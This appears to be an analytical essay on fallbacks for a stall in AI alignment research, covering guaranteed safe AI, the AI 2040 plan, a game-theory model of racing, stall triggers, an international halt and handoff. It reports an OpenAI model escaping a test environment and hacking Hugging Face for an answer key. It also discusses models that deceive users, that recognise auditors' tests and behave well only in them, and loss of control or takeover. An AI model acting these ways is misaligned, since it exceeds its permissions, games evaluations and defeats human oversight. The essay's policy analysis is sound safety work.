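People who think only guarantees can make advanced AI safe want them ready before more capable models are built. Among the founders of the field, Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to this view. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a 2024 post about Dalrymple's programme, calls the programme the most credible alternative to scaled-up transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its author considers transformers too flawed to offer a credible path to safety, partly because ambitious attempts to interpret them seem unlikely to work. Given the pace of AI research, waiting for guarantees would almost certainly mean a long halt, so the position depends on politics as much as on mathematics.

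Dalrymple and colleagues' portfolio requires much less. People can support work on guarantees alongside other safety research even if they think a stall is unlikely, just as they insure a house that will probably never burn down. ARIA still funds such work through its toolkit. The sums are small by industry standards. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. ARIA's entire £59 million programme would pay for that level of use by a little over a hundred researchers for one year.

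Waiting for a stall seems to be more of a default than a position with public advocates, but there is a reasonable argument that work requiring a lot of effort now may soon require much less. Dalrymple reasoned this way when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its programme, and he was right about proof search. The argument fails for work that takes a long time whoever does it, such as collecting five years of data on a power grid, which can't be done in the six months after a stall.

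The most sensible of these three positions is therefore to fund guaranteed safe AI alongside other work, as long as most of the money goes to world models, specifications and trials with real operators. A general programme of proof research would duplicate what AI companies are already doing.

### Trusted human-level AI first

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al., AI Futures Project, July 2026) proposes first building trustworthy AI at roughly human level, then having it work out how to make its successors provably safe. Under the scenario's "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

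Kokotajlo explained the technical plan to 80,000 Hours:

1. Several AIs from different companies monitor everything an AI does. Other AIs try to get past the monitors, and developers fix each weakness they find.
2. Developers use interpretability, cleaner training data and redesigned training to produce AIs that match top human experts and are honest, though without proof that they will stay honest in every situation.
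3. Very large numbers of these AIs do alignment research.
4. They develop the mathematics and new architectures for more capable AI that people can understand or prove things about.

If the last step fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, and thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be either. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve the problem in a few years.

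Here, trusted AIs are supposed to build guaranteed safe AI, so it isn't ready when developers can no longer trust more capable AIs. The plan works if alignment checks remain good enough for AIs at the level of human experts and fail only above that level. Kokotajlo thinks the checks will remain good enough because a human expert can still say what the right behaviour would have been on tasks at this level. This is plausible for most research tasks, but less so for the conceptual arguments that experts already disagree about. If the stall comes before developers can trust human-level AIs, there are no trusted AIs to carry out the fourth step, and people need whatever tools they built beforehand.

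The plan also needs a lot of time and cooperation. By the plan's own estimate, something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, who did more than anyone to launch guaranteed safe AI as a research programme, now thinks alignment is much easier than he once thought. He explained why in two written conversations in 2026. *Dialogue* was with Gabriel Alfour, who disagrees with him, and he published *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* with Vals.

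Until about 2012, he believed that a mind superhuman in every field would also be superhuman at morality. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero then learned superhuman strategy with no moral understanding, and he concluded that an AI could be highly capable without being moral. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves learning nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and making them more coherent. He thinks models released between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold in understanding the concept of good.

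He has also changed his mind about speed. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been better, but he told Alfour that "it's too late now, the only way out is through." In his view, openly available methods are now so close to dangerous capabilities that stopping would leave the world exposed. He wants aligned AI soon, for example to rebuild critical software in verified code.

Alfour replied that current models regularly deceive their users, and that he would expect terrible results from giving them more power. Dalrymple accepts that they deceive people, but claims they have learned what good behaviour is, even if they don't reliably practise it. He would still require them to use formal verification tools for critical systems, and he continues to work on those tools.

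Dalrymple's new view makes a stall look less likely, but it is weak evidence for anyone else. He says he regained confidence by talking to language models about the question, and his reasons include "non-transferable" evidence from direct investigation. If developers' confidence in a model rests on impressions that other experts can't check, and those experts disagree, the developers are already close to a stall. Dalrymple also mentions a remaining risk of 5–8% and calls it unacceptable, which is reason enough to want a fallback.

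### Whether rivals would accept the delay

A developer that relies on guarantees gives up speed and profit, while its rivals may not. In his first thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple addressed this with a simple game in which two players each choose either guaranteed safe AI or a race to build unrestricted AI. He argues that both could agree to use guarantees if these made the world safe enough for unrestricted superhuman AI in under 15 years, and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

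The model gives a value of 1 to winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out to be aligned, and 0 to an accident. Its main assumptions are that:

- unrestricted AI causes an accident with a probability of 50%, and guaranteed safe AI with a probability of 0.6%;
- a player who uses guarantees while the other races wins only 5% of the time;
- losing to a rival's aligned, unrestricted AI is worth 0.1, but losing to a rival with guarantees costs almost nothing, because that rival would share the benefits.

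The delay also has a cost. Let α₀ be the fraction of unrestricted AI's value that guaranteed systems provide during the delay, and T the length of the delay in years. Money a year from now counts for γ = 1/1.0533 as much as money today, based on an interest rate of 5.33%. The fraction of the total value that remains is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

For a successful programme, the thesis assumes a ten-year delay and an α₀ of 16.9%. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.59, α is 0.169 × 0.41 + 0.59, or about 0.66. A player would lose a third of the value, not five sixths, because most of it comes after the delay. The expected results for one player are:

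| | Rival uses guarantees | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses guarantees | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The player does best by matching the rival, whether the rival uses guarantees or races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable only between players who trust each other. With these numbers, a player should choose guarantees only if the chance that the rival does so is above about 57%.

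The thresholds of 15 years and 5% are round figures. Under the model's formulas, cooperation is stable if α is at least about 0.51, which allows a delay of just over 14 years when α₀ is 5%.

The result depends far more on how dangerous the players think racing is. With a ten-year delay and the other assumptions unchanged, a player who puts the accident risk of unrestricted AI below about 34% does better by racing, even against a rival who uses guarantees. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot make cooperation stable. If that risk is the 5–8% that Dalrymple now mentions, his model predicts a race. At 8%, racing against a rival who uses guarantees is worth 0.91, while using guarantees too is worth 0.66. Even players who discount the future by only 1% a year would do better by racing against such a rival unless they put the risk at about 9% or more.

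More players make agreement harder. If a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it, there is a 59% chance that five rivals all comply. With six rivals, the chance falls to 53%, below the 57% the model requires.

Dalrymple argued for international governance at the Bletchley summit, but told Vals that he now has little hope for it. Governments have lost interest in cooperating on AI safety, and he thinks the spread of open models and China's progress in making chips have made proliferation unavoidable.

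Rivals may well refuse a ten-year delay on present evidence. A stall could change their minds if it raised their estimate of the danger, because that would change their payoffs. But they would have to believe the stall was real, and a leading developer that announces one has an obvious interest in slowing everyone else down. They would also want to know what guaranteed systems are worth, but nobody has measured α₀, and ARIA has dropped the test that could have helped.

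### Signs that should trigger a switch

Developers need to decide in advance what would count as a stall in alignment research, because by the time one happens they will have an expensive model and strong reasons to explain the evidence away. A trigger can fail by firing when research is merely slow, or after most of the warning time has gone.

**Disagreement between independent alignment checks** is one possible trigger. Suppose three auditors assess every new model, and each wrongly rejects a sound model 10% of the time. They will disagree about 27% of sound models, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a problem. Three disagreements in a row would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But if a new model arrives every six months, the third disagreement would come a year after the first, and a year is all the time the prepared team had to spare in the example above. The trigger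 will also never fire if a model recognises every auditor's tests and behaves well in them, because all three auditors will agree that it is safe. At least one auditor should therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

**Research that nobody can grade** is closer to the definition of a stall. Developers could send the same AI-written papers to several groups of reviewers who don't confer, and track how often the groups agree. They would have to do the same with papers by people, because experts also disagree about human conceptual research and the trigger would otherwise fire immediately. Reviewers may also agree because they all accept the same convincing mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.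 Developers could test the reviewers by planting known errors in some papers. If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors last year and 9 of 20 this year, their grading has become worse. They might still miss kinds of error that nobody has thought of planting.

**Repeated safety case failures** are the easiest sign for outsiders to follow. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. One failure is no reason to switch, because the developer may be able to replace the model, as OpenAI had done with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by November 2026. Several failures over a year or two, across different models and attempted repairs, would be much stronger evidence for switching. However, developers might rewrite the argument until someone accepts it. If reviewers pass a bad safety case 20% of the time, and the reviews are independent, a developer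 who submits five bad ones has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. An outside body should therefore record every attempt, including withdrawn ones.

Different decisions need different thresholds. Any one of these signs should be enough to start collecting data or building a backup controller, because starting takes few resources. Putting a new model behind a gatekeeper and keeping it there takes far more, so developers might wait until two of the signs have lasted for several months.

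Developers could write such triggers into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. OpenAI has already made public statements that could form part of a trigger. The company says that it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops ever better AI, and that development should depend on keeping human control. It also wants the law to require AI companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. But OpenAI doesn't specify in these statements what evidence would make it stop.

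In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. OpenAI paused training on its latest models, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) notes that the company did not halt all research. A company will evidently pause some work after a public failure. A stall might involve no such event, only a growing number of reports that experts interpret differently, so it is a much harder test of a company's willingness to stop.

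### An international halt

Countries could also respond to a stall by agreeing not to build more capable AI. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* calls this kind of outcome "costly non-failure", because people avoid losing control of AI but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Guaranteed safe AI would provide some of those benefits if it worked.

A halt is easier to start quickly than guaranteed safe AI because it needs no new science. Governments would mainly have to control computer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the factories that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries under their influence, so the two governments could restrict sales to licensed buyers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the size of data centres.

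Making a halt last is harder. *AI 2040* discusses a longer one, called Plan S. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* quotes it as saying that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to be stable and think that more capable AI would do little for safety research early on. hardlyworking1 worries that treaties don't last, and points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore put new data centres where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggests reducing the number of chips during a long halt and banning research into better ones, so that any later race would start slowly.

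Other critics worry about algorithmic progress. One reader, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers who remain free to publish would probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Gatekeepers and controls on large data centres would then not be enough.

A halt and guaranteed safe AI work better together than either does alone. A halt gives researchers years to develop guaranteed safe AI if it isn't ready, and useful systems with guarantees would make the halt easier to maintain. If only one is feasible, a halt protects against more kinds of danger because it doesn't require anyone to model them.

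### Human enhancement

Some people would use a halt to make humans more intelligent, in the hope that they could then solve alignment. A reader of the Plan A announcement thinks this would be the main purpose of a longer halt, since alignment may be far beyond people as they are now. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He also thought it very unlikely that the whole population could become dramatically more intelligent even within 60 years.

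Under the timing model, enhancement looks like a poor response to a stall. Genetically enhanced children would need about two decades to grow up and train as researchers, while the warning time is perhaps three years. Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software) might be quicker. A supplement to *AI 2040* guesses, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years of work by powerful AIs and an enormous budget. Nobody could verify that those AIs were aligned, although people might be able to use them under close supervision.

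### Handoff under remaining uncertainty

The last alternative is a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over most safety research and decisions about further AI development without being sure the systems are aligned. The supplement treats this as the default for a responsible company with a lead of only a few months. Such a company would stop making its models more capable once they could do all the necessary research. It would spend most of its remaining lead making them as trustworthy as possible, then hand over. The AIs would then have to give competitors a way to align their own systems that takes few resources, stay ahead of them, or find some way to stop them.

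Handoff needs no agreement between countries and could still bring all the benefits, but it is the only one of these fallbacks that depends entirely on the AI's aims. After a stall, nobody can confirm those aims, so a handoff at that point is closer to a decision to go ahead anyway than to a fallback. One *AI 2040* author concedes that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough for this role, and hopes that many years with human-level AIs would help. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives estimates of the risk of an AI takeover that range from 7% in the scenario with the most support for safety work to 75% in the one with almost none.

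If alignment looks too hard for a handoff, the supplement suggests that the company could let competitors overtake it and put all its resources into safety research that those competitors could use. The supplement also says it is doubtful that any chief executive would agree to this.

They also expect that companies won't deliberately decide to hand over control. People would gradually become too slow to follow what their AI systems were doing, and control would pass to the systems without anyone having judged them ready. A developer that sets no trigger could lose control this way.
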